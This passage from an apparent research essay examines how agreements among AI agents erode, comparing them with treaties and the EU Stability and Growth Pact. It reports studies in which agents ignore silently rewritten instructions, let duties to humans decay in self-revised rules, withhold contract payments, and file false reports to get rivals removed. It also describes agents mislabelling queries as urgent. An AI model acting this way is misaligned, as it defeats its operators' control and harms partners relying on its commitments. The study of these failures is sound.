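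(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Five tasks on one model family are weak evidence for such a broad argument. In a follow-up with two model families and ten tasks, the answers stayed far from the originals after the restoration, but Tallam accepts that the follow-up can't separate two explanations. The agents' "memory" may have carried something over from the decisive period, or adding any long text to the context may change an agent's answers. The first explanation seems unlikely, because the "memory" was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the edited instructions.

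Menon and colleagues provide better evidence that an agent's history can outweigh its instructions. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its instructions to give it the emissions goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude usually did so with reasoning enabled.

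A firm that restores the limit of 30 should therefore also correct the agent's notes and announce the change in the agent's context. The same inertia could delay an amendment that all three firms have approved. It could also protect the agreement by accident, because an agent with a long record of sending 30 may keep sending 30 for a while even if new instructions leave out the quota.

### How much history to keep

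Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer record of past dealings often makes agents less cooperative. Giving every agent a complete record may therefore be a poor remedy for lost commitments.

The experimenters had seven open-weight models play four games against copies of themselves: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which players each claim a sum and the lower claim earns a bonus. Games could run for 500 rounds. The experimenters told the agents that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and prompted them to aim for a high long-run total. They also varied how many past rounds the agents could see. The table gives some of the cooperation rates.

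| Model and game | No rounds visible | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 82% | 97% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

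Agents without any memory usually defected, so some history helps. The researchers found that extending the history further reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, while cooperation stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. These exceptions depended on the game as well as the model. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see the previous 80 rounds.

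To find the cause, Liu and colleagues kept the record in the trust game at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the record's content, rather than its length, caused most of the decline. When agents with long and short records played together, those with long records cooperated less, and in groups of three they also made the others cooperate less.

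Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the game where it did so most for Llama-3.3-70B, the model cooperated 6.9% of the time when it explained its moves with 80 rounds in view, but 100% of the time when it gave its move without explanation. The researchers suggest that reasoning lets an agent list old defections and use them to justify retaliation. As records grew longer, agents wrote less about trust and mutual benefit, but not much more about betrayal.

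The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%, and it also rose in the other three games. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate with everyone, including defectors.

A long record is risky because it is more likely to include an accidental defection. Suppose somebody defects by accident in 1% of rounds, and nobody retaliates. An agent has a defection in view about 2% of the time if it sees two rounds, and about 55% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸⁰) if it sees 80. If it retaliates, its own defections also go into the record.

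A short memory can still deter violations. In the two-agent quota game, suppose Birch retaliates whenever Alder exceeded the limit in either of the last two rounds. If Alder exceeds the limit once and then keeps to it during two rounds of retaliation, it gets 5 + 0 + 0 = 5, compared with 9 for three rounds of mutual restraint. If it exceeds the limit in every round, it does no better than under permanent retaliation. But an accidental violation now leads to two rounds of retaliation instead of ending the agreement.

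The agents in these games had a record of one another's moves but had not agreed on anything. An agent that has made an agreement needs permanent access to its terms and to the cases the parties have settled. It can probably do without a full list of its partners' old offences, but it would need more than two rounds of history to detect slow growth in request rates.

### Agents that rewrite their own rules

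Agents may also revise their own instructions, and competition can then determine which revisions survive. Chassang (2026) simulated this in *Interactive Alignment* with 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. An agent running on gpt-6-luna managed each farm under a constitution, a list of up to ten plain-language rules that was also the agent's only memory.

1. Every farm plants a crop, and the software pairs each barley farm with a hops farm.
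2. The partners read each other's constitutions and decide whether to trade. They need both crops to make beer, and either can refuse.
3. Each farm sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion.
4. Each agent revises its constitution. In a quarter of cases, the model first rewrites one randomly chosen rule from scratch, using only the events of the last round.
5. Forty farms close and forty new ones open. Farms that invested more are more likely to win a new farm, which inherits their constitution.

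All the farms started with a rule to send about half their beer to humans. A farm that follows it has only half as much to invest as one that keeps everything. Suppose 10% of farms keep everything, everyone trades, and nobody revises any rules. The selfish farms then make up 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%, of the new farms. Since 40% of farms are replaced each round, the selfish share rises to about 13% after one round and passes half after eight. A firm that keeps copying whichever of its agents completes the most work would select against such a rule in the same way.

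Chassang compared four starting constitutions, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each.

| Starting rules | Share of beer sent to humans | Total sent to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners that don't commit to sharing | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners that aren't equally selective | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Relax these rules when sharing is low | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

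Sharing declined under all four. Under the first three, it averaged about 6% over the last 20 rounds. The commitment to humans rarely vanished at once. Agents weakened it, attached conditions, merged it with growth goals or replaced it with notes about which seeds grew best, although the revision prompt told them to preserve existing rules. They changed what the farms owed the humans without the humans releasing the farms from any obligation.

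Refusing to trade with selfish farms works only while they are rare. Let u be the share of selfish farms, and suppose the other farms trade only among themselves and give away a share s of their beer. An enforcing farm then finds a willing partner with probability 1 − u and invests 1 − s of its output. A selfish farm finds one with probability u and invests everything. Enforcers grow faster only if

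(1 − s)(1 − u) > u.

When s is one-half, u must be below one-third. A run of unlucky revisions can push a population past that threshold, and from then on refusing to trade hurts the enforcers more than it hurts the selfish farms.

The fourth constitution addresses this by adapting to other farms' behavior. Its farms shared half their beer when their partner committed to sharing and 30% otherwise, and they relaxed their trading rules when average sharing fell below 40%. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Humans also receive less under this approach when most farms are already sharing less with them.

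The experiment's settings probably explain part of the decline. A 25% chance of rewriting one of ten slots gives any particular rule a 2.5% chance of being overwritten each round. Even without competition, a rule would have about an 8% chance (0.975¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 rounds, unless a later revision restored it. Chassang chose a high revision rate to speed up the process and save money. The more successful constitutions also mentioned sharing in two or three separate rules, so a single rewrite was less likely to remove it. An experimenter could test how much the trading rules contributed by writing the plain sharing rule into three slots, leaving out the trading rules, and seeing whether sharing lasts as long.

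## The comparison with human treaties and institutions

The histories of the ABM Treaty and of Japan's research whaling resemble what might happen to the quota, which is one argument for using human history to predict how AI agents will treat their agreements.

1. Human agreements often weaken although nobody repeals them.
2. They weaken through mechanisms that researchers can identify.
3. AI agents are subject to the same mechanisms.
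4. So agreements among AI agents will weaken in similar ways.

Comparing a treaty with an agreement among AI agents is useful only to the extent that the same causes can weaken both. A treaty that weakened because a new government came to power has little bearing on a database quota that agents have agreed to. But if the treaty weakened because its wording didn't cover some case, the quota may well weaken for the same reason.

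Few writers have directly compared agreements among AI agents with treaties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared an AI system's reward with a contract, and writers who ask whether AI could make institutions permanent mostly consider governments and constitutions. The comparison with treaties therefore rests mainly on research about governments.

### How often human agreements weaken

The ABM Treaty and the whaling convention are well known partly because something went wrong with them. Treaties that run smoothly, such as those on postal delivery, attract much less attention, so a list of famous failures exaggerates how often agreements weaken.

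*On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that no empirical procedure can establish the general level of compliance with international agreements. Some scholars hold that states generally comply, and others that states violate agreements whenever it suits them. The paper treats both views as untestable starting assumptions.

Researchers disagree about individual norms too. Some scholars have described the norms against torture, mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and the use of force as dead or dying, and have said the same of the norm that states must formally declare war. Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz reply in *Why norms rarely die* that none of the five is dead. They argue that compliance rises and falls, interpretations shift, and governments add exceptions, but norms seldom disappear. This is partly the baseline problem again, since a researcher who counts violations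 may report that a norm is dying, while one who notices that violators still deny what they did may call it healthy. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) also notes that assessments of a norm's robustness vary widely with the concepts and theories used.

In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) used six case studies to examine why some challenges abolish a norm while others only limit it. They found that challengers resort to non-compliance when a norm is not part of an international negotiating system. The quota has no amendment procedure, so their finding implies that an agent that wants a higher limit is likely to start by exceeding the current one.

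*Things we lost in the fire* (Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of dispute over norms. Governments may argue about whether a norm applies to a situation without questioning the norm itself, or they may argue about whether the norm is valid at all, which often weakens it over time. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) adds that a norm can also weaken if a dispute about its application becomes permanent. In the book's contemporary cases, challengers moved on to attacking the norm itself because they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly, while in its historical cases the challengers' power mattered more.

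Cedar disputes how the limit applies if it asks whether a port closure counts as urgent, but it disputes the limit's validity if it asks why it should accept any limit. By these findings, only the second question should cause much worry, unless the agents never settle the first. But the broad reading of "urgent" spread without any dispute, and research on open disputes cannot show what happens to norms that change without one. A group of agents that argues about "urgent" may be in better condition than one that doesn't.

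So human agreements do sometimes weaken without repeal, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often.

### Four kinds of gradual change

The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen (2009), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, offer the best-known classification of the mechanisms. They argue that institutions don't enforce themselves. Rules never cover every situation, and the people who apply them usually didn't write them. Since rules also affect who gets what, people with different interests contest their meaning and enforcement. They expect gradual change in the gaps between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement.

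The table gives their four kinds of change, with an invented equivalent for the quota.

| Kind | What happens | Mahoney and Thelen's example | Equivalent for the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones, suddenly or as people defect to them | Market institutions compete with state control in China and Cuba | Alder and Birch buy guaranteed capacity and abandon the quota |
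| Layering | People add new rules to the old ones | A school system adds vouchers and keeps its neighbourhood schools | The firms adopt one exception after another |
| Drift | A rule stays the same while changed conditions alter its effect | Japan's ruling party avoided moving parliamentary seats to the cities as voters moved there | Two more firms start using the database |
| Conversion | People turn an old rule to new purposes by exploiting its ambiguity | American reformers used Congress's power over interstate commerce to support labour rights and civil rights | Alder labels its routine queries urgent |

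Mahoney and Thelen took the idea of "drift" from Jacob Hacker, whose 2005 work on American welfare policy used the narrower term "policy drift" for cases in which a policy stays the same while circumstances change around it. The US federal minimum wage is a standard example. Congress set it at $7.25 an hour from 2009, and by 2025 inflation had cut its purchasing power by about a third. Drift in this sense differs from norm drift, because everyone still understood the rule in the same way and employers could comply with it fully.

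Policy drift would occur in the quota example if two new firms began sending 20 requests a minute each. Alder, Birch and Cedar still send 30 each and consider 30 the limit, so their norm has not drifted and their commitments have not eroded. But the total is now 130, and the database slows down. An observer who checked the agents against the original text would find nothing wrong. In norm drift, the agents' understanding changes, even if circumstances do not. Returning to the original text can therefore correct norm drift but not policy drift, which requires a new text.

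Mahoney and Thelen use "drift" more broadly than Hacker, because they also apply it to neglected enforcement. American workplace safety laws, for example, have had very different results under different presidents, depending on how vigorously officials enforced them.

Norm drift doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. Conversion comes closest, but it involves people who deliberately exploit a rule's ambiguity, and in the port closure example nobody pursued a new purpose.

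Mahoney and Thelen also predict which kind of change will occur, based on whether defenders of a rule can block changes to it and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing it.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block changes** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block changes** | Displacement | Conversion |

The quota belongs in the top right cell, because any amendment needs the consent of all three firms and "urgent" leaves a lot of discretion. In such settings Mahoney and Thelen expect "parasites", actors that depend on an institution but use the letter of its rules to violate their spirit. Their example comes from Ato Onoma's research on Kenya, where con men sold forged land documents. The fraud worked only because people trusted the documents, and it gradually destroyed that trust. An agent that falsely labels its queries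 urgent likewise depends on its partners accepting the label.

Mahoney and Thelen consider conversion difficult when defenders have strong vetoes, because a veto can also cover how people apply a rule. This assumes that defenders notice the changes they might block, but Cedar can't veto a note that its software never loaded. If agents are often unaware of changes, conversion should be more common among them than the table predicts.

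The classification comes from case studies, mostly of domestic politics, and its predictions are broad. It also assumes unequal power, with winners and losers who form coalitions. Three identical agents with equal quotas and no backlog would have little reason to contest anything, though they could still make copying errors.

### The Stability and Growth Pact

The European Union's limit on government deficits went through several of these changes while its central number stayed the same. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, set reference values of 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) for annual deficits and 60% for public debt. In 1997, largely at Germany's insistence, governments added the Stability and Growth Pact, which laid out deadlines and penalties. Under the "excessive deficit procedure", the European Commission examines a government's budget and makes recommendations, and finance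 ministers decide in the Council. A euro-area country that failed to correct its deficit could eventually face a fine of up to 0.5% of GDP.

Germany and France exceeded the 3% deficit limit in 2002 and 2003. The Commission recommended moving both countries to the last stage before sanctions, but on 25 November 2003 the ministers in the Council declined and declared the procedures "in abeyance". The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004, the Court held that the Council could fail to adopt a recommendation for lack of the necessary majority, but could not suspend the procedure in a way the rules did not provide for. By then, the pressure on the two governments had eased.

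In 2005, the governments changed the Pact openly. Until then, a recession normally excused a deficit above 3% only if output fell by at least 2% in a year, though smaller falls could sometimes qualify. After the reform, any fall in output, or a long period of very low growth, could be enough. Ministers also had to consider "other relevant factors", and governments could get more time to correct their deficits. The procedures against both countries ended in 2007, after their deficits fell below 3%.

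After the debt crisis that began in 2009, EU governments made the penalties harder to block. From 2011, a fine that the Commission proposed for a euro-area country would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers voted against it. In 2016, after Spain and Portugal had failed to correct their deficits, the Commission recommended cancelling their fines, and the ministers agreed. The new voting rule had moved much of the discretion from the ministers to the Commission without removing it. Governments suspended the normal requirements in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2024 they adopted another reform based on multi-year spending plans, but kept the limits of 3% of GDP for deficits and 60% for debt.

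In 2003 the ministers refused to enforce the 3% limit, although nobody disputed the number, which is drift in Mahoney and Thelen's broad sense. The 2005 reform was layering, since it added new considerations around the limit. It was also a valid amendment, whatever its merits. Mahoney and Thelen predict both outcomes where a rule's defenders can block formal change, as they can here because every member state must agree to change the treaty limits.

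The Pact also shows policy drift in Hacker's sense. If a government runs a deficit of d% of GDP every year and GDP grows by g% a year in money terms, its debt settles at roughly d/g of GDP. With a 3% deficit and 5% growth, debt settles at 60%, so the treaty's deficit and debt limits are consistent at that growth rate. With growth of only 3%, the same deficit leads to debt of about 100%, so a government could stay exactly at the deficit limit every year and end up far above the debt limit.

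AI agents could easily repeat some parts of this history, such as adding exceptions around a fixed number or keeping a number whose effects have changed. The events of 2003 are a weaker comparison because they depended more on power. The two governments that needed leniency ran the euro area's largest economies. Alder would have similar influence only if Birch and Cedar needed Alder for something besides the quota.

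### Ambiguity or weak enforcement

Researchers also disagree about why governments break agreements. Chayes and Chayes attribute much non-compliance to ambiguous treaty language, governments' limited capacity to do what they promised, and the time that social and economic change takes. A government may sincerely accept a pollution limit but lack the inspectors to enforce it at factories. This "managerial" view favours clearer rules, technical help and regular reviews over punishment.

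Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is generally good and that governments have achieved it with little enforcement. But they argue that this does not show that more demanding treaties could survive without enforcement, because governments often choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, gives a related reason for undemanding treaties. Governments are often unsure how burdensome a commitment will be, so they negotiate cautiously and write treaties that mostly preserve the status quo.

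The repeated game can represent the difference. An agreement is deeper if it changes behavior more, which can increase both the gain from mutual restraint and the temptation to cheat. The table applies the earlier formula for w, the weight on the next round, to made-up payoffs.

| Agreement | Both comply | Cheating alone | Retaliation | Least w needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
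| Original quota | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Deep | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0.63 |

At w = 0.4, only the shallow agreement holds. An observer who studied only shallow agreements would see perfect compliance and might conclude that sanctions were unnecessary. The deep agreement is worth the most to both parties, but it holds only with a stronger threat or a partner that cares more about the future.

On the managerial view, most violations by the AI agents would stop if the firms defined "urgent" and gave each agent an accurate request counter. Downs and colleagues would expect those measures to work while the limit barely hinders the agents' work. If each agent's backlog doubled, violations should return unless the agreement included sanctions strong enough to deter them.

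Earlier experiments give some support to both views. The scheduling tool in Tang and colleagues' study reduced broken promises without any threat of punishment, as the managerial view predicts. But in Sajja and colleagues' catering contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol often withheld the last payment even though the terms were clear and it had the money.

Forbidding unprovoked breaches of those contracts in the prompt made them much rarer, which suggests a remedy. Neither side of the debate has to consider it, because treaty partners cannot rewrite a government's instructions. An operator can rewrite its agent's instructions but still has to want the agent to comply, so the debate over enforcement may apply better to the three firms than to their agents.

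### Where agents differ from governments

The Council declared Germany's deficit excessive in January 2003 and voted on the next stage in November. Over those ten months, an agent sending 30 requests a minute would send about 13 million, and it could stretch the meaning of "urgent" in any of them. Speed also helps a partner object, since Cedar's agent could answer Birch within seconds of seeing a new interpretation. Drift is most dangerous when agents act within seconds but only people can correct them, perhaps at a weekly meeting.

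Unlike a government, an AI agent can be copied, and a firm can run thousands of copies. A single update can give all of them the same misreading of an agreement, whereas 27 governments have separate lawyers who may each spot a different problem. Copying can also protect an agreement. The firms could keep a copy of each agent from the day they agreed on the quota and later ask it whether a port closure counts as urgent, while the negotiators of the ABM Treaty could only testify from memory and old papers.

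Agents can also keep exact records, which prevent arguments about what they wrote, though they may still disagree about what the words cover. The ABM dispute depended partly on a secret and incomplete negotiating record, while three agents can store every message they exchanged. But a complete archive would not have stopped the drift in "urgent", since the original messages never defined the term.

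A larger difference could be that AI agents are easier to inspect than governments. Arms inspectors can count missile launchers but cannot examine a government's intentions. In principle, Birch could run a copy of Alder's agent on hundreds of test cases, including some that reward cheating, before relying on the agent's promise. But firms rarely want to reveal their agents' instructions and notes to competitors, and Alder could replace its agent after the test. Openness also isn't enough by itself, since sharing declined in Chassang's simulation even though the farms could read one another's constitutions.

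Governments cannot easily escape their reputations, since France is still France after an election. Alder's firm might retire an agent that others distrust and start another under a new name. Suppose Birch trusts every newcomer. If the switch takes no time, Alder can exceed the limit and get 5 in every round. If it takes one round, during which Birch retaliates, Alder alternates between 5 and 1. This averages 3, the same as keeping to the limit, and is slightly better because the 5 comes first. With two rounds of retaliation before each switch, keeping to the limit pays when

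3(1 + w + w²) ≥ 5 + w + w²,

which requires w to be at least about 0.62. Tracing each agent to its firm removes the problem, provided the firm itself cannot easily change its name.

Treaties are a better comparison for AI agents than contracts, because contracting parties can usually turn to a court, while agents have no court of their own and governments often lack one too. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only with the parties' consent, and Japan narrowed its consent after losing the whaling case. But Alder, Birch and Cedar are firms, so they may be able to sue one another under ordinary contract law. They are unlikely to do so over ten extra requests a minute, and a court would also have to decide whether the agents had authority to bind the firms.

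These differences mostly affect how fast agreements weaken and whether anyone notices. Agents and governments still share two problems: the wording of an agreement can be unclear, and a party can gain by cheating. The analogy therefore gives researchers a reasonable list of failures to look for, including policy drift, which an experiment with fixed conditions cannot reveal. It can't be used to predict how many agreements will fail, because even the rate for humans is unknown.

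### Could AI make institutions last?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the mental work people do, could make institutions far more stable than any in history. "Lock-in" means that a feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. Their argument can be stated in five premises.

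1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed description of a set of goals almost indefinitely, because error correction repairs damaged copies.
2. An institution can also store an AI system that understands those goals, and ask it how they apply to new cases.
3. Developers can make AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given.
4. The institution can compare its working systems with stored originals, and reset any that have changed.
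5. An institution with overwhelming economic and military power can defeat rivals and rebels, and can survive disasters by keeping copies in many places.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it would be technically feasible for such an institution to pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years, but they do not claim that this would be good.

The argument is appealing partly because some familiar causes of change in human institutions need not apply to AI. Holden Karnofsky notes in *Weak point in most important century lock in* that every powerful person eventually dies, and a lot changes when power passes to children or allies. Digital minds need not age. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, William MacAskill similarly contrasts AGI-based institutions with the Supreme Court, which has to interpret the US Constitution long after its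 authors died. His longer paper, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), answers the common objection that the effects of present actions "wash out" over time. He is not very confident that AGI-based institutions will appear, but thinks them likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends heavily on the premise about reliable goals. If developers train a system that pursues something slightly different from what they intended, perfect storage preserves the mistake, and resetting the system later only restores it.

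Checks between copies also fail when the copies share a weakness. Suppose an institution puts each decision to three copies, and each copy gets it wrong with probability 0.001. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong about three times in a million (3 × 0.001²). But if a tenth of each copy's errors come from a flaw that all three share, all three are wrong together once in 10,000 decisions, about 33 times as often. Adding more copies of the same system would not reduce these shared errors. A persuasive argument that exploits the shared flaw could convince every copy to change the goals at once. Using different models would reduce the risk, although Reid and colleagues' figures on shared wrong answers suggest it would not eliminate it.

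A stored original also can't recover a decision nobody made. If the three firms ask their first-day agents about the port closure, Alder's copy might call it urgent and Cedar's might not. The parties had not settled the case, a problem Hart described for rule-makers. Comparing the copies would show that the parties never agreed, which is useful, but someone would still have to choose an answer. This objection is weaker for an institution with one founder and one stored system, because such an institution needs only a consistent answer.

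In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson doubts that even a power that dominated Earth could last for ever, because he expects it to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years. His argument is a reason to doubt that such a power could last trillions of years, but not that it could last millions. Competition on Earth is a more immediate difficulty, because an institution may have to change its goals to keep up with rivals, or lose power to those that change theirs.

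No dominant institution backs the quota. Each firm controls its own agent and can replace it, and most firms that rent a model cannot keep a copy after the provider withdraws it. Preserving the original agents would still help against copying errors and forgotten meanings, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to comply. Alder could consult a perfect copy of its first agent and learn that the limit was 30 and that its queries were not urgent, but it could still send 50.

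## What keeps agreements from weakening

Birch and Cedar could give Alder a reason to comply by penalizing any agent that exceeds the limit. Such sanctions address deliberate breaches, but agents can also use them against rivals that have done nothing wrong.

### Reports and sanctions

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated competitions. In one, agents advertised products on social media, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they preferred. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and simulated users picked the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake that they could empty by overfishing. Each competition had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products. Agents could report rule-breakers, and any agent the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

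Half the agents in each group were bad. Ye and Steinhardt created some by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the competitions. They created others with prompts, ranging from an order to win at all costs to an explicit one to use reports as a weapon.

Under the simplest mechanism, any report removed the agent it named. The retrained agents filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had suggested it, so in the advertising and chatbot competitions the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing competition, the same agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what each agent stood to gain. An advertiser benefits when any rival is removed, but a fishing agent benefits most when an overfisher is removed. Under the quota, Alder would gain if either partner were removed, because that would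 free at least 30 requests a minute.

Having a small language model check each report before anyone was punished made removals more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of competition and type of bad agent, and made no difference in the other. But an agent whose false report failed the check could try again in the next round without penalty. Removing every agent whose report failed the check prevented this, though it also removed agents that had made honest mistakes.

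Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score, based on its numbers of valid reports (v) and false reports (f):

reliability = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the target's suspicion score rises by the reporter's reliability, and the checker looks at the case once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough, while an agent with a poor record needs supporting reports from others. An agent can keep its reliability up by mixing valid reports with false ones, so the final version gives each false report more weight than the last. The first counts k times, the second 2k times, and so on. The table applies the formulas, with k = 3, to an agent that files equal numbers of valid and false reports.

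| Reports so far | Equal weight | Every false report counts three times | Rising penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 valid, 4 false | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 20 valid, 20 false | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

With the rising penalty, an agent that has filed four false reports would have to report the same target five more times, without support, before anyone checked.

The next table shows how well each mechanism removed agents that had broken the rules while sparing those that hadn't. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random.

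| Mechanism | Advertising, retrained agents | Chatbots, retrained agents | Chatbots, agents told to abuse reports | Fishing, retrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 |
| Reliability, equal weight | 2.30 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 |
| Reliability, rising penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 |

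The rising penalty came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and usually needed less checking than a system that examined every report. Removing false reporters worked far better against agents with explicit orders to cheat, but did worse than chance against the retrained chatbots. The rising penalty is therefore safer when a designer doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

These scores measure whether a mechanism removed the right agents. They don't measure whether the remaining agents kept the norms better over time, and 15 rounds would be a short test of that. Removal is also too severe for a group of three, where losing one member leaves little of the agreement. Birch and Cedar need a smaller penalty they can apply often, and they need to avoid false accusations. False accusations raise the share of real breaches they must recognise for restraint to be worthwhile.

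### Practice in enforcing

A group that rarely sees violations can lose its readiness to respond to them, as the agents in Axelrod's norms game did. A 2022 experiment by Raphael Köster, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggests that practice helps. They trained agents by trial and error to forage for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so the agents had trouble learning to avoid it. The agents learned better when the berry was taboo and others punished anyone who ate it. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, further improved the group's overall returns. The researchers explained that the second taboo gave agents more practice in enforcement, and that agents learned to comply only after others had learned to punish.

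Those agents changed with every round of training. A language-model agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so practice would have to affect it through the text it reads. If the log shows that the last time an agent exceeded the limit, another objected within a minute, the agent reading it has evidence that the others still enforce the limit.

The three firms could get this benefit without a useless rule by holding drills. Once a month, a randomly chosen firm would send 35 ordinary requests in a minute, or label a few routine requests urgent, and the other two agents would have to object. Drills would also show how often the agents recognise a breach. If they catch nine of twelve drills, the rate is around 75%, though twelve is a small sample. The main danger is that an agent sees the excess and copies it without ever learning that it was a drill. The firm should therefore identify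 the drill afterwards in the same log.

### Four ways to sustain cooperation

Sanctions are only one way to make restraint benefit an agent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms using six models and four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game.

- With repetition, the same players keep meeting and can see the last three rounds. Each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another.
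- With reputation, players get new partners every round and see how those partners recently behaved. A fuller version also shows how the partners' earlier partners behaved.
- With mediation, players can hand their move to a program whose plan everyone knows, for example to cooperate only if all players have delegated to it.
- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their moves, and software collects the money.

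For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan, and the group voted on which to use. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-scoring models became more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not apply that simulation to reputation.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
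|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The quota game, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows why contracts are effective. Suppose a contract requires an agent that exceeds the limit alone to pay its partner t. If the partner holds back, exceeding now earns 5 − t instead of 3. If the partner exceeds, holding back earns t instead of 1. If t is above 2, holding back is better in both cases, even if the agents never meet again.

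Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players, although universal defection also remains stable. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the models did better where they could easily see what a mechanism had changed. For example, a contract states the new payoffs, whereas players have to interpret a reputation. He also warns against using the scores to rank families of mechanisms. The experiment tested only one or two designs of each, and the reputation designs gave players no way to agree on what counted as bad behavior.

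Selection favoured cooperation here, but in Chassang's simulation it eroded the farms' sharing with humans. The results probably differ because a contract makes cooperation benefit the agent that cooperates, whereas a farm that gave beer to humans got little in return. Competition among agents may therefore preserve agreements that benefit their members but erode duties to outsiders.

CoopEval is better evidence about how agents start cooperating than about whether they continue. Its repeated games lasted five rounds on average, and players couldn't break contracts because software enforced them. For the quota, software could easily collect a payment for every request above 30, but it couldn't identify which requests were urgent.

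### When an agent may drop a commitment

Agents also abandon commitments when they have no motive to cheat, as when assistants in Wei and colleagues' workplace chat dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. In 1993, Nicholas Jennings argued that coordination depends on commitments together with rules for reconsidering them. (He called these rules "conventions", but not in Lewis's sense.) A typical rule lets an agent reconsider when it has achieved the goal, when the goal has become impossible, or when the reason for pursuing it no longer holds. A social rule adds that the agent must tell the others who are relying on it.

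Such rules matter more for agents that reread their instructions at every step, since each reading is a chance to drop the commitment. An agent that reads a commitment 1,000 times a day and wrongly drops it in 0.1% of readings has about a 63% chance of dropping it at least once a day (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it reconsiders the commitment only after one of the listed events, and two occur in a day, the chance is about 0.2%.

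But an agent that rarely reconsiders may keep working towards something pointless. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff found that simulated agents did better if they seldom reconsidered their plans when the world changed slowly, and often when it changed fast. A limit on database requests changes slowly, so Alder's agent should reconsider it only if, say, the operator changes the database's capacity. It would then have to notify Birch and Cedar before acting differently.

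### A price for withdrawal

Sometimes a commitment becomes so burdensome that everyone would be better off if the debtor could withdraw. In the 1990s, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed "levelled commitment" contracts, in which each party can withdraw by paying a penalty set in the contract.

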